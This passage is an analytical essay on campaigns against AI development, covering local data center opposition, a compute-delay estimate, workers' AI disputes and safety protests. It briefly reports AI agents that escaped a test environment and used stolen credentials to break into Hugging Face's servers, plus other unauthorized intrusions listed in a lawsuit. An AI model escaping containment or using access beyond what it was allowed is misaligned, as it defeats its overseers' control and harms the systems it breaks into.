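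The town of Umatilla, which wanted data centers, resisted Oregon's permit pause. It has more than 20 data center projects in operation or development, about a fifth of the state's total. Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reports that five of the town's six councilors voted to declare a state of emergency over the expected financial loss. The city manager said the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk, and the resolution authorized him to go to court. Local control can also work against campaigners, because a town that depends on data centers for its budget loses money by refusing more of them.

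### The federal response

President Trump called New York's order a "terrible decision" the day after Hochul signed it and demanded that she reverse it. He argued that the projects would go to states such as Texas and Florida and that the United States risked losing its lead in AI to China. Hochul kept the order in place. The Next Web reported that Trump had no way to lift it.

The Trump administration has pushed for preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making their own AI rules. It is unclear whether preemption would help a company that has lost a zoning vote, because the administration's executive order left data center zoning to the states. In 2025, before that order, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a preemption measure from a larger bill. In a policy framework released after the order, the White House urged faster construction and again asked Congress to preempt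 state AI laws.

Congress has focused on electricity costs. The House overwhelmingly passed legislation requiring state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the power they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). On September 30, Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican bill meant to shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers (Sivak and Merino, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, 2026). Members of both parties evidently thought voters cared about the issue. Neither measure would have halted construction, and councils may more readily approve a data center that pays for its own power.

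### A Dutch town against Meta

The Netherlands had a similar fight several years earlier. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a town of about 23,000 people, voted 11 to 8 to let Meta build what would have been the country's largest data center on farmland nearby. Opponents objected to the loss of land and to giving one American company so much of the country's renewable electricity. In February 2022 the national government paused new permits for the largest data centers for nine months. In March a local party that opposed the project came first in Zeewolde's council election. Meta suspended its plan that month and abandoned it in July.

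Zeewolde's voters had a more direct effect than most AI campaigners can hope for, because an election happened to fall before Meta began building its data center there. The effect also reached beyond the town, as the national government later confined such data centers to a few areas. Meta announced a large data center in Spain in the same month that it suspended the Dutch one, though it may have planned to build both.

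Not every halt outside the United States is a response to protest. Denmark, for example, has paused new grid connections, and a shortage of grid capacity could cause such a pause without any protests.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Two organizations supply most of the numbers. Heatmap Pro, the research arm of an energy news site, counts cancellations that followed local opposition. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs, adds together the projects that opponents blocked and those they delayed.

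| Who counted | Period | Projects | Size | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2023 | 2 | Not given | Canceled |
| Heatmap Pro | 2024 | 6 | Not given | Canceled |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | At least 25 | 4.7 gigawatts | Canceled |
| Data Center Watch | May 2024 to March 2025 | Not given | $64 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |

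Data center cancellations grew about twelvefold in two years from a very small base, according to the Heatmap Pro figures in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that nearly 100 projects met some opposition in 2025, so most contested projects survived at least until the end of the year. Gizmodo reports that about 40 percent of projects facing sustained opposition were canceled.

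The $130 billion is harder to interpret because it is the announced value of whole projects, which companies would have spent over several years, and it counts a delay of a few months the same as a cancellation. The biggest cloud companies expected capital spending of more than $690 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026). The $130 billion equals 19 percent of that amount, but this is not the share of the year's building that opponents stopped. Fortune (2026) put the value of blocked projects at between 8 and 20 percent of a year's capital spending and judged that the companies could absorb it.

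Opposition is also only one reason projects run late. As many as half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could face delays, according to a report by the data firm Sightline Climate, covered in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of capacity showed no sign of construction, although data centers usually take 12 to 18 months to build. The causes of delay included power constraints and shortages of grid equipment. A project that faces local opposition but is also waiting for a transformer could easily be counted as delayed by residents.

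"Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate," a professor named Aldrich says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. Such a move may delay the company by only a few months. Some companies may move abroad instead. A cancellation can cause no delay at all if the developer was considering three sites for one data center and always meant to drop two.

Moody's, the credit rating agency, considered semiconductor shortages a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition, according to the same Fortune article. When chips are scarcer than buildings, a company that loses a site can install its chips somewhere else, and the total amount of computing hardly changes. Opponents begin to reduce that total only when companies have more chips than they can house and power.

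### Who opposes data centers, and why?

The number of active groups opposing data centers in the United States rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in Fortune (June 2026). In a Heatmap Pro poll cited in the same article, about seven in ten people opposed having a data center near their home. People often say the same about prisons and landfills, so this doesn't necessarily mean they want fewer data centers overall.

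Research from June 2026 reportedly found that few opponents live near a data center and that most also distrust AI. That would not fit the usual picture of neighbors protecting their own street. Groups such as PauseAI could benefit, because people who already distrust AI may be open to joining a campaign about the technology itself. But opponents who don't live near an existing data center may live near a proposed one, and the residents who attend hearings may differ a lot from opponents in a national survey.

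Opponents of data centers give mostly practical reasons. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, November 2026) studied 798 Reddit posts about data centers and more than 102,000 comments on them. Two engineers wrote the labeling rules and checked a sample by hand, and a language model then labeled each post as for, against or neither. The model labeled 31 percent of posts as against, 12 percent as for and the rest as neither. Posts against data centers drew about 180 comments each, compared with 54 for posts in favor.

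Koyama and colleagues then sorted the opposing posts by argument into four groups, none of which was fear of AI. About 43 percent of the posts concerned water and electricity use, and 34 percent concerned secretive or disputed approval processes. Another 13 percent were calls for moratoria or other political action, and 8 percent were about who would profit and who would pay.

The labeling rules probably inflated the measured opposition. One rule counted news of a rejected data center as a post against data centers, even if the person who shared it had no opinion. Any concern about water, power, cost or health also counted as opposition, though somebody can worry about water and still want the project. Koyama and colleagues kept only 12 of the 96 favorable posts when they looked for themes, partly because the model had mislabeled some of them. Reddit users are not a representative sample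 of residents, and the data end in January 2026, before most of the local moratoria.

Surveys also find practical worries, though answers vary with who asks. Koyama and colleagues cite a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 38 percent of Americans said data centers raise home energy costs, while 6 percent said they have a positive effect. They also cite a 2025 survey by Airedale, which sells cooling equipment to data centers, in which 45 percent expected a data center to benefit their community and 19 percent expected harm.

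People who object to a data center's water use may also distrust AI. A county board can refuse a project because the wells might run dry, but it usually has no power to refuse one because superintelligence might be dangerous, so people who hold both views have good reason to argue about water. This makes it hard to tell how many opponents would be satisfied if a developer solved the water problem, as the developer in Tucson largely did.

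### How much could lost hardware delay AI?

AI progress depends on both algorithms and compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. A new training method that gets the same result with half the chips has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers multiply the amount of hardware by how efficiently algorithms use it to get a measure called effective compute.

If hardware grows threefold in a year and algorithms become six times as efficient, effective compute grows 18-fold. The threefold figure is illustrative, while the sixfold one is close to an estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025).

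Now suppose campaigns remove 10 percent of the hardware. Effective compute falls to 0.9 times what it would have been, and the delay is the time *t* it takes to grow back:

18^*t* = 1/0.9, so *t* = ln(1/0.9) / ln(18) = 0.105 / 2.89 = 0.036 years

That is about 13 days. The answer is small because anything that grows 18-fold a year grows by a tenth in under two weeks.

The calculation assumes that the loss happens once and that hardware then grows as fast as before. It assumes that frontier developers lose the same share as everybody else, although a company short of chips might limit its users' access before cutting training. It assumes that only effective compute determines how capable models are. It also assumes that algorithms improve on schedule however much hardware researchers have. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running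 experiments on the same chips.

At the other extreme, algorithmic progress might depend entirely on hardware, so that researchers reach each new level of efficiency only once they have a certain amount of compute. A shortage of chips would then delay algorithms too, and both would recover only as fast as hardware grows. Hardware grows only threefold a year, so the delay from losing 10 percent of it becomes ln(1/0.9) / ln(3) years, or 35 days.

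| Share of hardware lost | Delay if algorithms improve regardless | Delay if algorithms depend entirely on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6 days | 17 days |
| 10 percent | 13 days | 35 days |
| 20 percent | 28 days | 74 days |
| 50 percent | 88 days | 230 days |

The truth is probably between the two columns, and the research is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements in training methods behind two leading models and found that about half could have been developed under a limit as strict as eight high-end chips. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the largest past gains in efficiency depended on scale. For example, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved far more compute in large training runs than in small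 ones. If future gains are like that, a shortage of hardware would also make new algorithms less useful.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders had estimated. That fits the illustration, in which algorithms account for about 62 percent of growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. It also suggests that a company could keep improving its models for a while with few new data centers. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to take the longer delays seriously. He was describing one company, and others may rely more on very large training runs.

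So far campaigns have probably removed much less than 10 percent of the hardware. The 4.7 gigawatts canceled in 2025 equal about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects American data centers to need by 2035. Losing 4 percent permanently would delay AI by 5 to 14 days. This estimate is very rough because it compares one year's cancellations with a total for a decade later. Including the cancellations since 2025 would raise the estimate, but developers have surely replaced some of the lost sites, which would lower it.

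Slowing the growth of hardware year after year would matter more than any one-time loss. If campaigns cut that growth from threefold to twofold a year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year instead of 18-fold, and AI would fall about 51 days further behind its current pace each year. If progress in algorithms depended entirely on hardware, the delay would grow by 135 days a year. To slow hardware growth that much, opponents would need to win in enough places to leave developers short of sites. In the first quarter of 2026, when Data Center Watch counted its 75 blocked or delayed projects, American data center lease commitments passed $850 billion, a record.

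## What have workers won over AI?

Workers have won enforceable limits on how some employers use AI, but very little say over how companies build it. Screenwriters and teachers can pressure their employers over the use of AI, but AI companies seldom need their labor. Google and OpenAI depend on the researchers who build their models, but most of those researchers have no union, and no contract gives them a say in what their work is for.

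### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, began a 148-day strike in May 2023, according to its own summary (WGA, 2023). SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, began a 118-day strike that July, according to Camoin Associates, an economic development consultancy. Pay mattered at least as much as AI in both strikes.

Before the strike, the studios' only offer to writers on AI was an annual meeting about technology. Under the contract that ended it, a studio can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. The most useful rule may be the one about pay. Without it, a studio could generate a rough script with AI and hire a writer to fix it for a rewrite fee, which is lower than the fee for an original screenplay. The contract requires the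 studio to treat that writer as the script's first writer, so using an AI draft doesn't lower the fee.

Actors won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes replicas that a studio makes with the performer's help, for example by scanning the performer, from ones it makes without that help. Studios generally must get the performer's consent and pay them.

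Reuters' *Hollywood strikes sap economy as industry readies for revamp* put the cost of the strikes at more than $6 billion in lost wages and business, and cited a Moody's estimate that the new contracts would cost studios $450 million to $600 million a year. The strikes may therefore have cost ten times as much as a year of the studios' concessions. Fortune (2023) reported that California's treasurer made a similar comparison during the strikes, urging studio heads to weigh the $429 million cost of settling with writers against billions in further damage.

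But much of that damage fell on caterers, prop houses, crew members and the strikers themselves. The studios lost less, and at least one saved money at first because production had stopped, according to *Warner Bros. says the Hollywood strikes saved it $100 million last quarter* (Hagy, 2023). By September, Warner Bros. expected the strikes to reduce its earnings for the year by $300 million to $500 million. Studios can keep earning from finished shows for months, so strikers have to be able to go without pay for longer than that.

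The contracts protect the people a studio hires but don't set how many it must hire. One talent agent told Reuters that the number of scripted series could fall from 599 in 2022 to 350 or fewer in 2024. Studios had started cutting back before the strikes because of falling advertising revenue and pressure from investors, and the agent expected the new labor costs to reduce production further.

### What later contracts added

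The unions have since extended these terms without striking. In 2025, SAG-AFTRA and the advertising industry agreed on a contract for commercials that in most cases requires 48 hours' notice before work on a digital replica, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

The Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds one. According to the union's summary, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can request a discussion about the license and any payment to writers. The summary lists neither a right to veto the license nor a guaranteed payment. The union's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, for which it won $280 million in new contributions from the companies.

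Actors negotiated over synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters not based on any particular person. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was expected to ask that any production using one pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. The idea was nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, the best-known synthetic performer. According to studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, this was a nonstarter. Instead, a studio that wants to use a synthetic performer in a role a union member could play must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the performer adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica. If they can't agree, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and these can exceed what an actor would have earned.

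The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so much depends on how the first few arbitrators interpret it. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks the uncertainty will deter studios, as will a process he expects to take about a month. That seems plausible for a film on a tight schedule, but less so for a studio planning to use the same synthetic performer in 20 productions, because it would have good reason to fight one case to the end.

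Actors ratified the deal on June 4 with more than 90 percent of the vote, on a turnout of about 19 percent of eligible members, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026).

### Teachers and a secret formula

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a commercial statistical model that uses pupils' test scores to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their learning. A low score could contribute to a teacher losing their job. Texas law forbids public school teachers to strike, so their union and several teachers sued the district in 2014.

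*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes, notes that the teachers could not at first examine the model because it was a trade secret. The teachers used that secrecy to argue that firing people over a score nobody could check denied them due process. In 2017 a federal judge let that claim go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to fire teachers over scores they could not verify.

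EVAAS is much simpler than a modern AI model, but employers now use AI to screen and rate workers too. The same legal argument could apply to at least some public employees. Private employers generally don't owe their workers this kind of due process.

### Did these wins change how companies develop AI?

In each of these disputes, workers won limits on an organization that used the technology, not on the company that built it. Other school systems, for example, kept using EVAAS. These wins might slightly reduce demand for some AI products, but nobody seems to have shown that they led a developer to build a different model.

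The writers' licensing clause comes closest to shaping AI development, because scripts are training data. But studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so they decide whether to license them. The writers' union says developers have already trained models on its members' work without consent, so in October 2026 it joined other entertainment unions in supporting The New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

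Book authors got further by suing a developer directly. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of their books. Pi and colleagues count this as a change in how the company handles training data. But the judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the settlement affected how Anthropic acquires books more than whether it can train on them.

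### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Unlike Hollywood's writers, Google's employees could refuse to build a system. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI drone program, and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google let the contract expire in March 2019. It also pledged not to develop AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

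The contract was worth only a few million dollars, so Google gave up little by dropping it, and Palantir took over the work. The pledge could have mattered more because it covered future contracts. Google kept it for almost seven years, then removed it in February 2025. In a blog post he co-wrote, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cited global competition for leadership in AI.

Google had also made it less likely that employees would repeat their success over Maven. In 2021 it took on Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government that employees opposed. Pi and colleagues report that the contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, so the protesters were asking for something the company had promised not to do. Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over Nimbus in 2024. According to a former employee who resigned over Maven, it had also shut down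 many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

### The employee letters of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to refuse as well. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on February 27, and the total eventually reached nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

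The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Some OpenAI employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Employees probably deserve some of the credit, but it is impossible to separate their influence from the customers'.

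Google's employees had less success. On April 27 more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google cannot see how anyone uses its models on a classified network, because such networks are cut off from the public internet. Any limits in the contract would therefore depend on trusting the Pentagon.

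Google signed a classified deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Nolan reported that under the agreement, Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that, according to experts, nothing in it obliges the Pentagon to comply. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, roughly half a percent of the workforce. Nearly 5 percent of a much smaller workforce had signed the Maven petition. One Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal.

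Even a letter with ten times as many signatures might have failed. The cost to Google of conceding had risen from a few million dollars to a share of a market worth tens of billions. Google had also just seen the Pentagon punish a competitor for refusing.

Some Google DeepMind employees in London have tried to unionize, which might give them more lasting influence. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that 98 percent of Communication Workers Union members there voted in favor. Google told Fortune that there had been no vote to unionize. Both statements may be accurate, since only existing union members voted, while recognition would cover about 1,000 staff. On May 20 Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move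 to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The request was for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, so employees could win recognition and still have no formal say over military contracts.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings by October 2, and the two sides argued publicly about them a week later.

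In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

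OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

OpenAI did not say what information it meant, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be at least partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other researchers at OpenAI may now be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator. The three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

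### What happened in 43 disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in how institutions respond to people who challenge their use of AI. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "strike" and "lawsuit", and added cases from news reports and two earlier studies. This gave them 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped adding cases once they were learning nothing new. The final 43 include the Houston teachers' lawsuit and the protest over Nimbus that followed the one over Maven.

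The institutions responded in six main ways, often using several in the same dispute.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | An eating disorder charity's vice president accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can challenge it | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover a New York company |
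| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Keep it secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disability care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Arkansas adjusted care for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing its algorithm |

Pi and colleagues sorted the outcomes into four kinds: individual relief, such as compensation or a corrected grade; repair or withdrawal of the system by the institution; broader changes in law or policy; and little or no result. A dispute could have more than one outcome, and individual relief did not always come before broader change. For example, Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the lawsuits against it was resolved.

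Success was often partial or reversible, as with Google's weapons pledge. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its formula but had not finished by 2026. Institutions sometimes withdrew a system, but a similar one then appeared elsewhere.

The quickest wins came when the harm was obvious and the institution had an easy alternative. British students got the exam-grading algorithm withdrawn in 2020 within days of receiving their results, because the government could use teachers' grades instead. Protests went badly when the harm had not yet happened and the demand threatened something the institution strongly wanted to keep. Pi and colleagues put the Nimbus protest in this group, along with the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems.

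Wins and losses may not be equally likely to leave a public record, so the share of wins among the 43 cases is not a reliable success rate. Suppose workers and members of the public start 1,000 disputes over AI and win 100 of them. If half of the wins but only 5 percent of the losses leave a good public record, a researcher will find 50 wins and 45 losses. The success rate will appear to be 53 percent, though it is really 10 percent. Missing records could also make the rate look too low, since an employer that quietly drops a system after a private complaint leaves no record of a win.

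Pi and colleagues' choice of cases adds to the problem. One of their academic sources was about institutions that had abandoned an algorithm, so it was bound to supply cases in which the system was dropped. They also looked for variety, so their sample shows what kinds of cases exist but not how common each kind is. They describe the study as exploratory and don't offer a success rate.

### Will automation take away workers' leverage?

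A strike hurts an employer because the work stops. If AI can do the strikers' work, the employer loses less and can hold out longer. On this view, any leverage workers have over AI is temporary.

Suppose a ten-week strike would cost a company $100 million, while meeting the union's demands would cost $60 million. The company should settle. But if AI can maintain half of the company's output, the strike would cost only $50 million, and the company would refuse. AI needs to maintain only 40 percent of output for the union to lose its advantage. The demands may also become more expensive to meet, since a promise not to replace staff with AI costs an employer more as AI gets better at the job.

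Workers can lose their jobs even when AI is a poor substitute for them, if their employer is willing to do without the service they provide. This happened at the eating disorder charity in Pi and colleagues' study. In March 2023, the staff of its telephone helpline voted to unionize. Within days, managers told them that the helpline would close, and the charity planned to direct people to a chatbot. Managers cited the legal risk of handling calls from people in crisis. The charity withdrew the chatbot that spring after it gave a user dieting advice, but did not bring the staff back.

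The argument is weaker when a product needs every part of the work. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks in making a film but audiences still insist on human actors, the actors can stop the whole production. Partial automation can then concentrate leverage among fewer workers before further automation removes it. Legal rules can also preserve leverage. American copyright protects only work with a human author, which gives studios a reason to keep writers involved however well AI writes.

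Hollywood's recent contracts can support either view. The unions won new AI terms in 2026 without a strike, which suggests that their power hasn't collapsed. But on AI, the writers mostly won a right to be informed and to discuss it. Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed this extension to the actors, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). The longer term keeps the AI protections in place while the technology improves. It also delays the next big strike until 2030, when AI may be able to do much more of the strikers' work.

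If workers' leverage is temporary, they would do well to use it soon to win rules that will outlast it. The Houston teachers' due process claim, for example, did not depend on their being hard to replace.

The same argument applies to AI researchers, whose employers are trying to automate AI research. The former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened workers and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. A researcher at Google DeepMind said that job cuts driven by automation had already made it harder to organize the kind of protest that ended Google's work on Maven.

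Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that AI workers still have power because their skills are scarce, they can easily change jobs, and they share a culture that has helped them organize before. Reis acknowledges that their resistance seems to have lessened in recent years.

The strongest evidence that AI researchers had leverage comes from a dispute over OpenAI's leadership rather than military work. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within days. The employees had a lot of power, but they used it to restore him when many of them were hoping to sell valuable shares. Researchers may have more power to slow AI development than they have so far wanted to use.

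Researchers also have inside knowledge and public credibility, even if they are easy to replace. A company can give a departing researcher's experiments to an AI system, but the researcher still knows what they saw. Legislators and journalists who want to know whether a company tested its models properly will still need witnesses. However, a company with fewer researchers has fewer potential witnesses, and it can limit what each of them sees. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly after they leave. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed got international attention for their warnings, but they lost their inside view of the company's next models.

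## Have safety campaigns changed what AI developers do?

Campaigners outside the AI companies can't withhold labor, so they have relied on open letters, hunger strikes, marches, a boycott and a lawsuit. None has clearly changed how a frontier developer trains its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, but the main reason seems to have been that their own models had misbehaved during testing.

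### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published a letter in which it asked every AI lab to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using systems already on the market.

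More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the labs did not agree to a pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, because they were in a "race to the bottom". In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute credits the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk.

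OpenAI may have come close to complying with the pause letter by coincidence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he was describing plans the company already had, so they were not a result of the letter.

The institute's next big appeal, in October 2025, called for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon. No frontier developer adopted the ban.

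Eleven months later, OpenAI took a position that sounds somewhat similar. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". He left out the requirement for public support. He asked governments to agree on shared safety thresholds, but until they do, OpenAI decides for itself what counts as safe.

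### Hunger strikes and marches

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, calling on the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's office in London. A handful of people took part, some of them in India. Trazzi told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that pressuring a company meant "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

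Trazzi had a narrower demand than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. The company made no such promise during the strike, but a few months later Hassabis told an interviewer that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. The hunger strike could have influenced that remark, unlike the London march of February 2026, which came after it. But the evidence that it did is weak, because Hassabis was answering a direct question and had already signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

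Trazzi later organized Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that asked chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else paused too. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On July 11, hundreds marched between the companies' San Francisco offices, some of them carrying a "Stop the AI Race" banner. Neither Transformer nor Hunter reported a reply from the companies.

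Around the time of the July march, Hassabis proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. The timing is only weak evidence that the march influenced him, because people seldom think up an international institution in a few days, and he could easily have been working on the idea for months.

### A boycott over other grievances

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT, involved far more people than any of these protests. It began in January 2026 over political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the use of an OpenAI model to screen résumés for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Organizers claimed about 17,000 pledges in the early weeks, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. By March 2, after OpenAI had signed its deal with the Pentagon, they were claiming 1.5 million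 participants, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026), though that total included people who had only shared boycott messages.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) gives better evidence that users were angry. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT mobile app at almost four times the usual rate, and downloads fell 13 percent. But if few people normally uninstall the app, those who did could still be a tiny share of OpenAI's more than a billion users.

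A basic ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. If one in ten of the boycott's 1.5 million participants canceled one, OpenAI would lose about $36 million a year, or about $360 million if all of them did. The smaller figure is probably closer to the actual loss, since most people use ChatGPT without paying.

Altman first defended the Pentagon deal by citing "technical safeguards" in the contract, then promised to renegotiate parts of it, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The boycott may have helped change his mind, but its organizers were not asking OpenAI to train its models more slowly.

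A boycott to slow AI would face an extra difficulty, because no frontier developer has stopped training and customers who want a pause therefore have none to switch to. Many people who left ChatGPT switched to Claude, made by Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Their switch rewarded a company for limiting how its models are used, but it also gave money to another frontier developer.

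### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The companies did not immediately comment (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a judge order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. The nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. A private group can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property itself, so the nonprofits also say that AI's dangers forced them to divert resources from other work.

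Safety campaigns draw their evidence largely from the companies' own accidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It then lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database.

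A court order would have a big advantage over a protest because it would bind all five companies at once, so none would lose ground to the others by obeying. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to halt. The suit also came too late to explain anything the companies did in August or September.

### Why did OpenAI pause?

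OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that look like what campaigners had been asking for. The table lists each decision with what had just happened inside the company and the nearest campaign event.

| OpenAI's decision | What had just happened inside OpenAI | Nearest campaign event |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the use of its best models in research, July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | San Francisco march, July 11 |
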